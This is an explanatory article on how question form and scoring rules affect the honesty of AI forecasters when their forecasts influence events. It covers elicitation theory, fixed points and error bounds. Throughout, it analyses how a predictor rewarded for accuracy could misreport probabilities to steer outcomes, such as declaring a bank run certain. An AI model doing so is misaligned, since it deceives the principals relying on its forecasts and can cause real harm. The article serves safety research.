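# How the form of a question affects the honesty and safety of AI forecasters

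## Scoring forecasts, and forecasts that change what they predict

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each possible outcome of a question. These outcomes make up the outcome set, which must cover every possibility without overlap. If the question is whether it will rain in Paris tomorrow, the outcomes are rain and no rain, and a forecast of 70% for rain implies 30% for no rain. The predictor is the person or AI system that reports the probabilities and is scored on them. The principal is the person or body that asks the question and acts on the answer. The question form consists of the outcomes listed, the conditions attached and the precision permitted, which together define what the predictor may report.

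AI-safety researchers became interested in forecasting because of a design they call oracle AI, a system that makes predictions but does not pursue goals in the world on its own. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, describe it as possibly safer than an autonomous agent and still useful for many purposes. But people act on predictions, and this can change the outcome. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail can lead depositors to withdraw their money. A predictor rewarded for accuracy may therefore score better by steering people towards a future that is easy to predict. How far it can do this depends partly on the form of the question.

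### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A principal cannot observe a predictor's beliefs, so it has to judge the predictor from the report and, later, the outcome. A scoring rule is a formula that turns the report and the outcome into a number. The Brier rule squares the difference between the reported probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). The result is a penalty, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% for rain scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. The logarithmic rule gives the natural logarithm of the probability the predictor put on what happened, so the same forecast scores −0.36 if it rains and −1.20 if it stays dry. Oesterheld and colleagues note that the logarithmic rule with its sign reversed is the loss that developers use to train large language models.

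Suppose a predictor believes that rain is 70% likely. The table shows the score it should expect for each of four probabilities it could report. The Brier penalty has a minus sign so that higher is better in every column. The last column uses a naive rule, under which the score is the probability the predictor gave to what happened.

| Report for rain | Brier | Logarithmic | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
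| 50% | −0.25 | −0.69 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.21 | −0.61 | 0.58 |
| 90% | −0.25 | −0.76 | 0.66 |
| 100% | −0.30 | minus infinity | 0.70 |

Under the Brier and logarithmic rules the honest report does best. Under the naive rule the predictor should claim certainty. A rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the true belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower one. For the Brier rule a line of algebra shows why. If the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected penalty is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The predictor can bring the second term to zero by reporting p = q. It can do nothing about the first, which measures how uncertain the event is, as long as its report leaves the event alone. (To speak of an AI system's honesty in this way, one has to assume that it has beliefs for its reports to match, and Oesterheld and colleagues make that assumption openly.)

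G(q) is the expected score of an honest predictor whose belief is q. For the Brier rule, G(q) = −q(1 − q), which is −0.25 for an even chance, −0.09 for a 90% chance and 0 for a certainty. Plotted against q, this is a bowl-shaped curve. Every strictly proper rule has a curve of this kind, because Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that a rule is strictly proper exactly when it comes from a strictly convex G. If a predictor with belief q reports p, its expected score is the height at q of the tangent to the curve at p. The tangent lies below the curve everywhere except at p, and the gap at q is the expected score lost by misreporting. For example, if a predictor believes 70% and reports 90%, the relevant tangent touches the curve at 90%, where the height is −0.09 and the slope is 0.8. At 70% the tangent's height is −0.25, the figure in the table.

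The curvature that makes honesty the best policy also makes an honest predictor's expected score depend on how predictable the world is. Some rules score yes and no differently, so a certain yes can earn more than a certain no, or the reverse, but the highest expected score always comes when one of the two answers is certain. If the predictor has no influence on events, its score depends partly on luck in the questions it gets.

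### When the forecast moves the event

A performative prediction changes the probability of what it predicts. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) collect documented cases in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*. A bank's estimate of a client's creditworthiness sets the client's interest rate, which affects the client's finances. House-price estimates on the property site Zillow affect sale prices. Doctors choose treatments partly based on predictions of how severe an illness will be, and the treatment affects whether the patient survives.

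Other forecasts do not affect what they predict. *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the Florida broadcaster Local 10, reports that Google DeepMind's hurricane model has predicted storm tracks more accurately than the US National Hurricane Center in 2026. These forecasts do not change a storm's course, but they can affect how many people it kills, because evacuations are based on them. Whether a forecast is performative therefore depends on which outcome the principal asks about.

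Some of the cleanest evidence comes from elections. Until 2005, people in France's western overseas territories voted after television channels had announced projections of the mainland result. A reform then moved their vote to the day before the mainland's. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) used this change as a natural experiment and estimated that knowing the projection lowered turnout by about 11 percentage points. Those who voted were also more likely to back the expected winner. These projections were very close to the final count, so an ordinary forecast made weeks ahead would probably have a smaller effect. A later working paper, *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections*, found that turnout fell by 3 to 4 points after exit polls came out during the second round, but called this result only suggestive because earlier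 elections showed similar trends.

In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) had 1,171 people play five rounds of a game in which voting for their team cost $1, and they gained $2 if the team won and lost $2 if it lost. Before deciding whether to vote, each player saw a projected vote share and a probability of winning. A win probability 20 points away from even odds cut voting by 3.4%, and one 40 points away cut it by 6.9%. The projected vote share had no detectable effect, although it varied only between 40% and 60%, which made an effect harder to find. In a companion survey experiment by the same researchers, the same polls could be reported as a 55% share of the vote or an 87% chance of victory. Asking "who will win?" rather than "by how much?" may therefore lead a principal to publish a number that keeps people from voting.

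The reaction function f describes this influence mathematically. If the predictor announces probability p, the event then has probability f(p). A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after it is announced, meaning f(p) = p. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty for influential forecasts, because a principal can rely on a forecast that remains correct once everyone knows it.

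In their example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and the bank's depositors read the paper. They choose a reaction function f with three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Each is an honest forecast, because the depositors' reaction makes the probability of a run equal to the one reported. When the forecast influences the outcome, the expected Brier penalty becomes f(p)(1 − f(p)) + (p − f(p))², and both terms depend on the report p. The penalty is 0.24 at the 60% fixed point and 0.09 at both 10% and 90%, so the score gives the predictor no reason to prefer a 10% chance of a run to a 90% chance. The lowest possible expected penalty, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which raises its probability to 94.6%. That report is false and also does the most damage. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the best-scoring reports are generally not fixed points.

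Sometimes a forecaster has no honest answer to give, because no forecast would be correct once people acted on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes a hypothetical intensive-care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% chance of dying without the extra care and a 20% chance with it. A forecast of 90% triggers the care, which lowers the risk to 20%, but a forecast of 20% leaves the patient without it and the risk at 90%. The most accurate forecast is exactly 70%, which is just too low to trigger the care, so 90% of these patients die, the highest rate possible.

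### Why a predictor would use its influence

This arithmetic does not imply that an actual system would search for the best-scoring report. Developers mostly train predictors by gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its error on examples. Gradient descent treats each outcome as fixed and does not account for how the model's answer might have changed it. Hudson nevertheless names four ways a predictor could come to exploit its influence.

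One pathway is internal search. A system may, by design or because it learned to, compare candidate answers by the score each can expect, taking into account how each answer would affect the event. In the bank example, such a system would settle on announcing that a run is certain. A second pathway is selection among models. Some training methods keep the best performers from a population of variants, and commercial competition has a similar effect. If one variant's answers push events in a predictable direction, it will have the better record, and people may keep it without knowing why it does better. A third is generalisation, since a model that learned from historical data is then used in a world that reacts to its answers. The last is training by a method other than gradients, to which the reassurance about how gradients work doesn't apply.

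Sceptics have a good reply to the third, which is that a model trained only on the past has never been rewarded for influencing events. Every event in its training data came out as it did whatever the model answered, so the reaction function was flat in every example and nothing pushed the model towards steering. Rubi and Johannes, two researchers who wrote on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI-safety research, partly agree. They think it plausible that many training procedures produce predictors that treat each question without regard to later ones. But they point out that a model may have learned to predict either what will happen given its answer or what would happen if it gave none. The two kinds of model give identical forecasts on past data and differ only when their forecasts can affect events. For instance, when a trusted system predicts the stock market, a forecast of rising prices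 makes prices rise, and a forecast of falling prices makes them fall. A model that takes its own answer into account then has several correct answers and has to settle on one by a criterion that nobody chose. Rubi and Johannes would like predictors to ignore the consequences of their answers, but they consider this unlikely to arise by default and know of no training method that makes it more likely.

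The sceptic's premise also stops holding once a developer retrains on questions that resolved after people had read the earlier forecasts, because the new data then reflect those forecasts' influence, which is hard to detect. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that if a model always gives the same forecast for the same facts, the record contains only one forecast per set of facts, so analysts cannot separate the forecast's effect from what would have happened anyway. Recording the forecasts and varying them at random would solve this, but few principals will want random variation in advice they pay for. Hudson's own evidence consists of theorems and experiments in a toy environment, so it is unclear how far deployed predictors behave this way. The sceptical reply looks strongest for a model trained once on old data, and weakest for systems that firms retrain often and keep or drop according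 to results.

### Who relies on AI forecasts

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions. ForecastBench is an accuracy index on which always answering 50–50 scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100. The best AI systems score 68.8 on it, and the typical "superforecaster", a human with a proven record, scores 68.9 (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*).

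Traders were early users. Alexander's essay *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (July 2026) describes a founder whose system turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on future events. Alexander's own test question, whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040, took five minutes and cost $8 to answer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) publishes weekly AI forecasts of catastrophic risks. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that staff at the National Hurricane Center use AI models as guidance for official forecasts. In Alexander's account, businesses and governments are still mostly potential customers, though three start-ups (FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic) already sell forecasts of what would happen if some condition held.

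Markets were already reacting to automated forecasts in 2018. On the night of that year's US midterm elections, a fault in the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight's live model briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of taking the House of Representatives. Westwood and colleagues recount that betting odds followed the forecast above 50% and that yields on US government bonds jumped by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point.

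### The forms a question can take

A principal worried about a bank can put the question in many ways.

- A yes-or-no question has two outcomes: will the bank suffer a run before 30 June?
- A question with a short list of answers has three or more: will the bank stay independent, merge with a rival, pass to the state or close?
- A limited question restricts how precise the report may be: is the chance of a run above or below 20%?
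- A split question breaks a list into separate yes-or-no questions: will the bank merge, and, as a question of its own, will it close?
- A question about an unread forecast supposes that nobody sees the answer in time to act on it: how likely is a run if this forecast stays sealed until July?
- A conditional question supposes that some event or decision occurs: how likely is a run if the central bank lends to the bank, and how likely if it refuses?
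- A coarse question uses a partition, a division of all the outcomes into groups that do not overlap, with only a few groups: will depositors get all their money back, by whatever route, or not?
- A joint question asks for the probability of every combination of several events: how likely is it that this bank and its largest rival both fail, that only one of them does, or that neither does?

The answer to a joint question is a joint distribution, and the probability of each event alone is a marginal probability. The same marginal probabilities can fit different joint distributions. If each of two banks has a 10% chance of failing, the chance that both fail could be 1% if the failures are independent, or 10% if one bank's failure always brings down the other.

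## Which kinds of answer can be rewarded for honesty

A principal often wants something simpler than a full set of probabilities, such as a single best estimate, the most likely outcome, or a yes or no on whether a risk is high enough to act on. Each of these is a property of the predictor's belief, meaning that it can be calculated from the full probabilities. Elicitation theory studies which properties a principal can get a predictor to report honestly by rewarding its answers, assuming the forecast does not affect the event.

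Suppose a principal asks how much money a bank will lose next quarter. The predictor believes there is a 40% chance of no loss, a 35% chance of a $10 million loss and a 25% chance of a $40 million loss. The mean of this belief is $13.5 million, the median is $10 million and the most likely outcome is zero. The predictor does best by reporting the mean if the penalty is the squared error, the median if the penalty is the absolute error, and zero if there is a fixed prize for being exactly right. A request for a "best estimate" is therefore ambiguous. The statistician Tilmann Gneiting argued in 2011 that anyone who asks for a single-number forecast should say in advance either which property they want, such as the mean or median, or how they will score the forecast.

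*Elicitation Complexity of Statistical Properties* (Frongillo and Kash, 2015) gives the standard definition of an elicitable property. A score elicits a property if, whatever the predictor believes, reporting the property's value under those beliefs gives a better expected score than any other answer. A property is elicitable if some score elicits it.

### The convexity test

Osband found a simple test in 1985 that rules out many properties. If two beliefs have the same honest answer, every mixture of the two must have that answer as well. In geometric terms, the set of beliefs that share an answer must be convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

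Suppose the answer "10" has the best expected score under belief A and also under belief B. Then it is also the best answer for a predictor who thinks A and B are equally likely to be right. Because an expected score is an average over outcomes, this predictor's expected score for any answer is the average of that answer's expected scores under A and B. Every other answer does worse than "10" under both beliefs, so its average is also worse.

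The mean passes this test. If one predictor is sure the bank will lose $10 million, and another thinks it equally likely to lose nothing or $20 million, both beliefs have a mean of $10 million, and so does any mixture of them. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, fails the test. A predictor who is sure of no loss should report a variance of zero, and so should one who is sure of a $20 million loss. But a third predictor, who thinks these two outcomes equally likely, should report a variance of 100 (in millions of dollars, squared). Any payment rule that made "zero" the best answer for the first two would also make it the best answer for the third. A principal who asks only for the variance therefore can't reliably reward an honest answer.

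The principal can solve this by asking for the mean as well. The variance equals the mean of the squared outcome minus the square of the mean. In the example, the squared loss is 0 or 400, so its mean is 200, and subtracting the square of 10 leaves 100. The principal can use squared error to elicit both the mean outcome and the mean of the squared outcome, because squared error elicits means. The predictor can also report the mean and the variance if the principal converts them into these two figures before scoring.

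Lambert, Pennock and Shoham introduced a measure of this kind of difficulty in 2008, which Frongillo and Kash later developed. The elicitation complexity of a property is the smallest number of figures a principal must ask for in order to work it out. It is one for the mean and two for the variance. If a question has n possible outcomes, n − 1 figures are always enough, because the predictor can report every probability but the last. (The definition needs some restriction on the figures allowed. Otherwise a predictor could encode a whole distribution in the digits of a single number, and every property would have a complexity of one.)

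Many bank regulators use expected shortfall, a bank's average loss in its worst few per cent of cases. Gneiting pointed out in 2011 that this measure is not elicitable, which raised doubts about whether regulators could check banks' forecasts of it. Frongillo and Waggoner recount in *Recent Trends in Information Elicitation* (2024) that Fissler and Ziegel resolved the problem in 2016 by proving that a score can elicit expected shortfall together with the loss that marks where the worst cases begin.

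Confidence, the probability that the predictor's best answer is right, has a similar problem if the principal asks for it alone. A predictor who is 90% sure that a bank will merge and 10% sure that it will close has a confidence of 90%, and so does a predictor with the reverse belief. An equal mixture of the two beliefs has a confidence of 50%, so confidence fails the convexity test. Frongillo and Kash show that eliciting confidence takes two values, and the natural choice is to ask for the answer and its probability.

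If the principal asks for an answer and a confidence but applies the Brier rule only to the confidence, the predictor can give an answer it knows to be wrong, report 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Adding 1 point to the score for a correct answer fixes this. If the predictor honestly reports a confidence of p, it expects to gain p points for correctness and lose p(1 − p) under the Brier rule. Its expected score is therefore p², so it does best by choosing the answer it considers most likely.

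A property can pass the convexity test and still not be elicitable. When the outcome is a continuous quantity, such as the exact size of a loss, the most likely value passes the test, but Heinrich proved in 2014 that no score elicits it. Frongillo and Waggoner describe an approximation. The principal fixes a width, say $1 million, asks for the interval of that width most likely to contain the outcome, and awards a prize if the outcome falls inside it. As the width shrinks, the middle of the interval approaches the most likely value.

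### Multiple-choice answers

Lambert and Shoham (2009) studied questions in which the predictor must choose one answer from a list and is paid based on that answer and the outcome. They worked out exactly when a payment rule can make honesty the predictor's best strategy.

For a yes-or-no event, a belief is a probability from 0% to 100%, and honesty can be rewarded only if each possible answer covers one unbroken range of probabilities. A principal can reward honest answers about whether the chance of a bank run is below 20%, between 20% and 50%, or above 50%. It cannot do so when the choice is between "40% to 60%" and "outside that range", because if "outside" earns the highest expected reward at 10% and at 90%, it also does at 50%.

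With three outcomes, a belief is a point in a triangle. In the example from Borgwardt and Frongillo (2017), *Power Diagram Detection with Applications to Information Elicitation*, the corners stand for certainty of sun, rain or snow tomorrow, and the centre gives each a one-third chance. The possible answers divide the triangle into regions. A payment that rewards honest answers exists exactly when these regions form a power diagram. In a power diagram, each answer has a point and a fixed number, and each belief belongs to the answer for which the squared distance from the belief to the point, minus the number, is smallest.

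The table shows four ways a principal might want to divide the triangle.

| Answer the principal wants | Regions of the triangle | Payment that works |
|---|---|---|
| The likeliest of the three | Three equal regions that meet at the centre | 1 for any correct answer |
| The likeliest, but with a lower bar for snow | Three regions that meet further from the snow corner | 2 for a correct "snow", 1 for a correct "sun" or "rain" |
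| Snow if it is at least 50% likely, otherwise the likelier of sun and rain | The snow corner cut off, and the rest split down the middle | None |
| Whether any outcome is more than 80% likely | Three separate corners that share the answer "yes" | None |

The second row would suit a city that wants early warning of snow. The predictor should say "snow" if snow is more than half as likely as sun and more than half as likely as rain. If rain is impossible, the chance of snow must be above one third. If sun and rain are equally likely, it must be above one fifth.

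No payment works for the division in the third row, even though each of its regions is convex. Take the line of beliefs on which snow is exactly 50% likely. The half where sun is likelier than rain is the border between "snow" and "sun", so those two answers must have the same expected payment there. On the other half, "snow" and "rain" must have the same expected payment. Expected payments change at a constant rate along a straight line, so two answers that tie on half of it tie on all of it, and all three answers therefore tie along the whole line. A predictor who is certain that it won't rain, and thinks sun and snow equally likely, would expect the same payment for saying "rain" as for either other answer. "Sun" and "rain" must also tie wherever sun and rain are equally likely. Two answers that tie on two different lines tie everywhere, so the payment could never favor one of them over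 the other.

Such failures are hard to spot by eye when there are many outcomes. Borgwardt and Frongillo show how to check whether an honest payment exists for a given division by solving a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly.

### A probability as a series of bets

The simplest multiple-choice question about a probability is whether it is above some threshold. Suppose the principal asks whether the chance of a bank run is above 30%. Answering "above" counts as a bet that wins 70 cents if there is a run and loses 30 cents if there isn't. Answering "below" pays nothing either way. If the predictor believes the chance is q, the bet is worth 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3 dollars on average. The predictor should therefore say "above" exactly when q is more than 30%.

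| Predictor's belief | Average value of "above" | Honest answer | Cost of the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −25 cents | Below | 25 cents |
| 28% | −2 cents | Below | 2 cents |
| 32% | +2 cents | Above | 2 cents |
| 90% | +60 cents | Above | 60 cents |

A predictor whose belief is close to the threshold loses little by giving the wrong answer. That is harmless if the predictor cares only about the payment, but even a small outside interest in one answer could outweigh a 2-cent loss. The principal also learns less than it would from a probability, since beliefs of 32% and 90% produce the same answer.

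The bet matches a decision the principal might face. A principal that can spend $30 to prevent a $100 loss should do so when the chance of the loss is above 30%. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) describes each threshold as a decision for someone with a particular ratio of cost to loss.

Schervish proved in 1989 that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of these bets over all thresholds. A predictor that reports 70% accepts every bet with a threshold below 70% and declines the rest. If it believes 70% but reports 90%, it also accepts the bets between 70% and 90%, and it expects each of them to lose on average. The Brier rule gives every threshold a weight of 2, so these expected losses add up to 0.04, the gap between the 70% and 90% reports in the earlier table of scores.

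The logarithmic rule gives threshold t a weight of 1/(t(1 − t)), which grows without limit as t approaches 0% or 100%. Its penalty for the same exaggeration is 0.15. The logarithmic rule therefore suits a principal who cares about the difference between a 1% risk and a 0.1% risk, while the Brier rule weights all thresholds equally. Because of this difference, the two rules can rank the same forecasters differently.

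These weights also show how much a principal can learn about a predictor's belief. For a rule to be strictly proper, every interval of thresholds must have some positive weight, as Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2025) restate in *Elicitation for sets of probabilities and distributions*. A rule for the question "is it above 30%?" puts all the weight on one threshold, so it is proper but not strictly proper. A principal can also use a rule that gives weight only to a band of thresholds, which *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) analyses. If the band runs from 10% to 40%, the predictor has a reason to report its exact belief when that belief falls within the band. Otherwise, the principal learns only whether the belief is below 10% or above 40%.

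A principal can measure a predictor's accuracy without seeing any of its probabilities. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) describes how to do this using bets that depend only on whether the predictor's probability is above or below a threshold. The principal asks about randomly chosen thresholds over many events, and can then estimate the score that the hidden probabilities would have earned.

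### Why ranges of probability are hard to reward

A predictor may not have a single probability to report. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (Singh, Chau and Muandet, 2025) gives the example of a weather forecaster with limited data who puts the chance of rain between 50% and 70%. The principal would like to know about this uncertainty. In *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities* (2011), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane proposed a version of the Brier score for forecasts with a lower and an upper probability. In 2012 they proved that no continuous scoring rule that gives a single number can be strictly proper for such forecasts.

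The bowl-shaped curve G, an honest predictor's expected score, helps to explain why. The expected score of a range, like that of a single-number report, is a straight line when plotted against the chance of rain. For "50% to 70%" to be the best report for a predictor with that range, its line must be at least as high as the curve throughout the range. Under the Brier rule, the curve is at −0.25 for a 50% chance, −0.24 for 60% and −0.21 for 70%. A straight line through the two end points is at −0.23 for 60%, so a predictor who is sure that the chance is 60% would expect a better score from falsely reporting the range. If the principal lowers the range's score until no such predictor would gain by reporting it, some single-number report has at least as high an expected score as the range whatever the true chance of rain, so a predictor with that range has no reason to reveal it.

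Forcing the predictor to give one number hides its range of probabilities. Schervish and colleagues consider a cautious predictor that judges each report by its worst expected score over the range. Under the Brier rule, this predictor reports 50% whenever its range includes 50%, so it gives the same report for a range of 45–55% as for 10–90%.

Singh and colleagues avoided the impossibility by making the payment random. The principal announces that, after the forecast, it will randomly choose how to weight the probabilities in the range. It then makes its decision using the weighted average and pays the predictor a share of the result. Because any weighting might come up, the predictor needs to report the whole range correctly. However, the proof assumes that the predictor judges its prospects by whichever weighting the principal draws. A predictor with a fixed weighting of its own would in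 effect have a single probability, and it isn't clear why it would adopt the principal's weighting instead.

Honesty is much easier to reward when the answer is a range for a quantity. A principal can ask for one figure that the bank's loss has a 5% chance of falling below and another that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These are quantiles, like the median, and Frongillo and Kash note that a principal can elicit any number of them.

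### Why an honest question may still be unsafe

Elicitation theory shows for which questions a principal can reward honest answers, but not which questions are safe to ask. Its proofs assume that the predictor's answer does not affect the probability of the event.

Suppose a newspaper publishes a predictor's answer to "is the chance of a bank run above 30%?". The chance is 60% if it prints "above", because depositors worry, and 10% if it prints "below", so either answer is correct once published. Under the bet described earlier, "above" earns 30 cents on average and "below" earns nothing, so the predictor should say "above".

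The principal could instead use penalties, charging the predictor 30 cents for a false alarm and 70 cents for a run it failed to warn of. When the answer has no influence, the penalties reward honesty exactly as the bet does, because under both the expected payoff is q − 0.3 higher for "above" than for "below". When the answer does affect the chance of a run, "above" costs the predictor 12 cents on average and "below" costs 7, so it should say "below". Switching from the bet to the penalties would therefore lower the chance of a run from 60% to 10%.

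## Two outcomes or more: honesty when the forecast has influence

When a forecast can change the event, a predictor may score best by reporting a probability that differs from its own estimate. Oesterheld and colleagues found that the maximum size of this gap depends on how many outcomes the question lists.

Suppose depositors react mildly to forecasts of a bank run. If the predictor announces 70%, the chance of a run is 70%. Each percentage point added to the forecast raises the chance of a run by a fifth of a point. The reaction function is f(p) = 0.7 + 0.2(p − 0.7), and 70% is its only fixed point. Its slope of 0.2 measures the predictor's influence.

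Under the Brier rule, the honest report of 70% has an expected penalty of 0.21. If the predictor says 71%, the chance of a run becomes 70.2%, so the report is off by 0.8 points. The squared error adds 0.00006 to the penalty. But a 70.2% event is slightly more predictable than a 70% one, which lowers the penalty by 0.0008, more than ten times as much. The predictor gains by exaggerating further until the two effects balance at a report of 76.7%, where the chance of a run is 71.3%.

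The table shows how the best report changes with the predictor's influence when the fixed point stays at 70%.

| Influence | Best-scoring report | Chance of a run | Gap | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 65.6% | 71.8% | −6.2 points | 0.206 |
| 0 | 70% | 70% | none | 0.210 |
| 0.2 | 76.7% | 71.3% | 5.3 points | 0.207 |
| 0.3 | 85% | 74.5% | 10.5 points | 0.201 |
| 0.4 | 100% | 82% | 18 points | 0.180 |

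The first row describes a forecast that makes the event it predicts less likely, for example because regulators step in when a run looks likely. The predictor does best by understating the danger, so that the regulators do less and the run becomes more likely. With positive influence, the predictor exaggerates, and once its influence reaches 0.375, it does best by claiming certainty.

### How large the error can be

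The size of the gap follows from the bowl-shaped curve G, which gives an honest predictor's expected score for each belief. If the predictor raises its report p slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

curvature of G × (f(p) − p) + influence × slope of G.

The first term rewards moving the report towards the truth. The second rewards pushing the event towards a probability at which honest predictors score better. Unless the best report is 0% or 100%, the two terms cancel there, so the gap between report and truth equals the influence times the slope, divided by the curvature. For the Brier rule, the slope at p is 2p − 1 and the curvature is always 2. At 76.7% the slope is 0.533, and 0.2 × 0.533 / 2 gives 0.053, the gap in the table. When the best report is 100%, the formula gives only an upper limit on the gap. With an influence of 0.4, that limit is 20 points and the actual gap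 is 18.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this limit holds for any number of outcomes, with suitable definitions of slope and curvature. A yes-or-no forecast can be off by at most half the influence under the Brier rule and at most about 0.22 times the influence under the logarithmic rule, which therefore has the better guarantee.

The formula also shows why an honest report is rarely the best one. For a yes-or-no question, the gap can be zero only if the influence is zero at that report or the curve is flat there, and the Brier curve is flat only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a reaction function drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the probability that the best report is a fixed point is zero. The theorem excludes reports that give any outcome a probability of exactly 0% or 100%. It also assumes that the forecast almost always has some influence, so it does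 not apply to forecasts of a storm's track.

A predictor can greatly change the chance of an event even when the gap between its report and the truth is small. Suppose the chance of a run rises by 0.97 points for each point of the forecast until it reaches 80%, and never goes higher. The only fixed point is 80%, where the expected Brier penalty is 0.16. If the predictor announces 0%, the chance of a run falls to 2.4% and the penalty to 0.024. The report is only 2.4 points from the truth, yet it has lowered the chance of a run by almost 78 points. Depositors would welcome that, but if the reaction were reversed, the same incentive would turn a 20% risk into a 97.6% one. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every strictly proper rule allows such cases when the influence can be arbitrarily close to 1. If the principal knows that the influence stays below some lower limit, the distance between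 the best report and the fixed point is at most the gap divided by one minus that limit. In the first example this is 0.053 / 0.8, or 6.7 points.

### Two outcomes: a rule that shrinks the error

For a yes-or-no question, the principal can make the gap as small as it likes by choosing a curve whose curvature is large compared with its slope. The exponential curve G(p) = e^(Kp)/K does this everywhere. Its slope is e^(Kp) and its curvature is K times as large, so the gap is at most the influence divided by K. The matching rule gives e^(Kp)(1/K + 1 − p) if the event happens and e^(Kp)(1/K − p) if it does not. With K = 20 and an influence of 0.2, the predictor in the first example reports 71.25%, and the chance of a run is 70.25%.

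The drawback is that the stakes vary enormously with the predictor's belief. The expected loss from a given misreport is proportional to e^(Kp), so it is e^(K/6) times as large at a belief of two thirds as at one half. This is a factor of 28 when K = 20, which may be tolerable. For an influence of 1 and a permitted error of 0.01, Oesterheld and colleagues' formula gives a factor of about 130,000. A misreport that costs the predictor one cent at a belief of one half would then cost it $1,300 at two thirds. However, their proof drops a factor of two, so the rule behind this figure only keeps the report within 1.4 percentage points of the truth. To keep it within 1 point, the principal needs K = 100, which raises the factor to about 17 million.

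Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under any rule with such a guarantee, the stakes must vary by a factor that grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among moderate probabilities. Between 25% and 75%, with an influence of 1, the factor must be at least 7 for an error of 1 point and more than 10^20 for a tenth of a point. The exponential rule needs a factor far larger than 7 for an error of 1 point, so a rule with less variation may exist for modest guarantees. To get near-perfect honesty from an influential human expert, a principal would have to pay cents in one part of the range and millions in another. An AI model trained with such a rule might predict badly wherever the stakes are low.

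### Three outcomes: an error that no rule removes

With three or more outcomes, the predictor can misreport the chances of some outcomes to influence the chance of another. Suppose a bank will merge, close or be taken over by the state, and the only fixed point is 60% for a merger and 20% for each of the others. Rival banks watch the forecast. For every 10 percentage points by which the reported chance of closure exceeds that of a state takeover, a merger becomes 1 point more likely, and the other two outcomes each become half a point less likely.

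| Outcome | Fixed point | Best report under the Brier rule | Resulting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merger | 60% | 60.8% | 60.8% |
| Closure | 20% | 23.7% | 19.6% |
| State takeover | 20% | 15.5% | 19.6% |

The predictor gives exactly the right probability for the merger. It misstates the other two probabilities because doing so makes a merger more likely, which makes the outcome easier to predict.

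Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can rule out such errors. With three outcomes and any given amount of influence, there is a level of error that every proper rule exceeds under some reaction function. As the influence approaches zero, this level falls only in proportion to the influence.

The reason is geometric. With three outcomes, a belief is a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl-shaped surface above it. Contour lines join the beliefs at which an honest predictor expects the same score. If moving the report along a contour moves the true probabilities uphill, the predictor's gain is the steepness of the bowl times the distance they move uphill. Its loss from misreporting is roughly the steepness times the distance the report moves, times the angle the contour turns over that distance. A steeper bowl therefore doesn't discourage misreporting, because it raises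 the gain and the loss equally.

Only a sharply turning contour would help, and no contour can turn sharply along its whole length. The proof takes one that encloses a circle in the middle of the triangle. This contour turns through at most 360 degrees over a considerable length, so part of it must be fairly straight. If the predictor shifts its report a short way along that part, its gain is proportional to the distance and its loss to the square of the distance, so it profits from moving some way. How far it moves depends on its influence. With two outcomes, there is no sideways direction, so every change in the report goes straight up or down the curve, where the principal can make the slope change as quickly as it likes.

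The theorem shows that the error cannot be eliminated, but not that it is large. For small influences, the proof's lower bound on the error is about 1.3% of the influence, where the error is the Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared errors over the three outcomes). An influence of 0.2 would give an unavoidable error of about a quarter of a percentage point, and only under the least favourable reaction function. The true minimum may be higher. On the evidence of the proof alone, a principal who would accept an error of 1 point has little reason to avoid a third outcome. The guarantee for two outcomes also covers only one question at a time, since a predictor that answers several yes-or-no questions may misreport on one to influence another.

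### Errors in simulated worlds

Oesterheld and colleagues also calculated best reports for the Brier rule in simple simulated worlds. For two outcomes, they used straight-line reaction functions with an influence between 0 and 1. Up to an influence of 0.5, the worst errors were as large as the theory allows. For example, with an influence of 0.2 and a fixed point of 87.5%, the predictor announces 100% but the event has a 90% chance. The worst error approaches 25 points at an influence of 0.5. It shrinks at higher influence because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely that even an extreme report is nearly correct.

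For five outcomes, they generated 1,000 random worlds. In each world, they drew the probabilities that would follow if the predictor declared any one outcome certain, and they gave a mixed forecast the corresponding mixture of those probabilities. The calculation took too long in 52 cases, which left 948. The average Euclidean distance between the best report and the truth was 0.100, and a quarter of the runs had an error above 0.138. For example, a forecast has an error of about 0.100 if it is 9 percentage points too high for one outcome and about 2 points too low for each of the other four.

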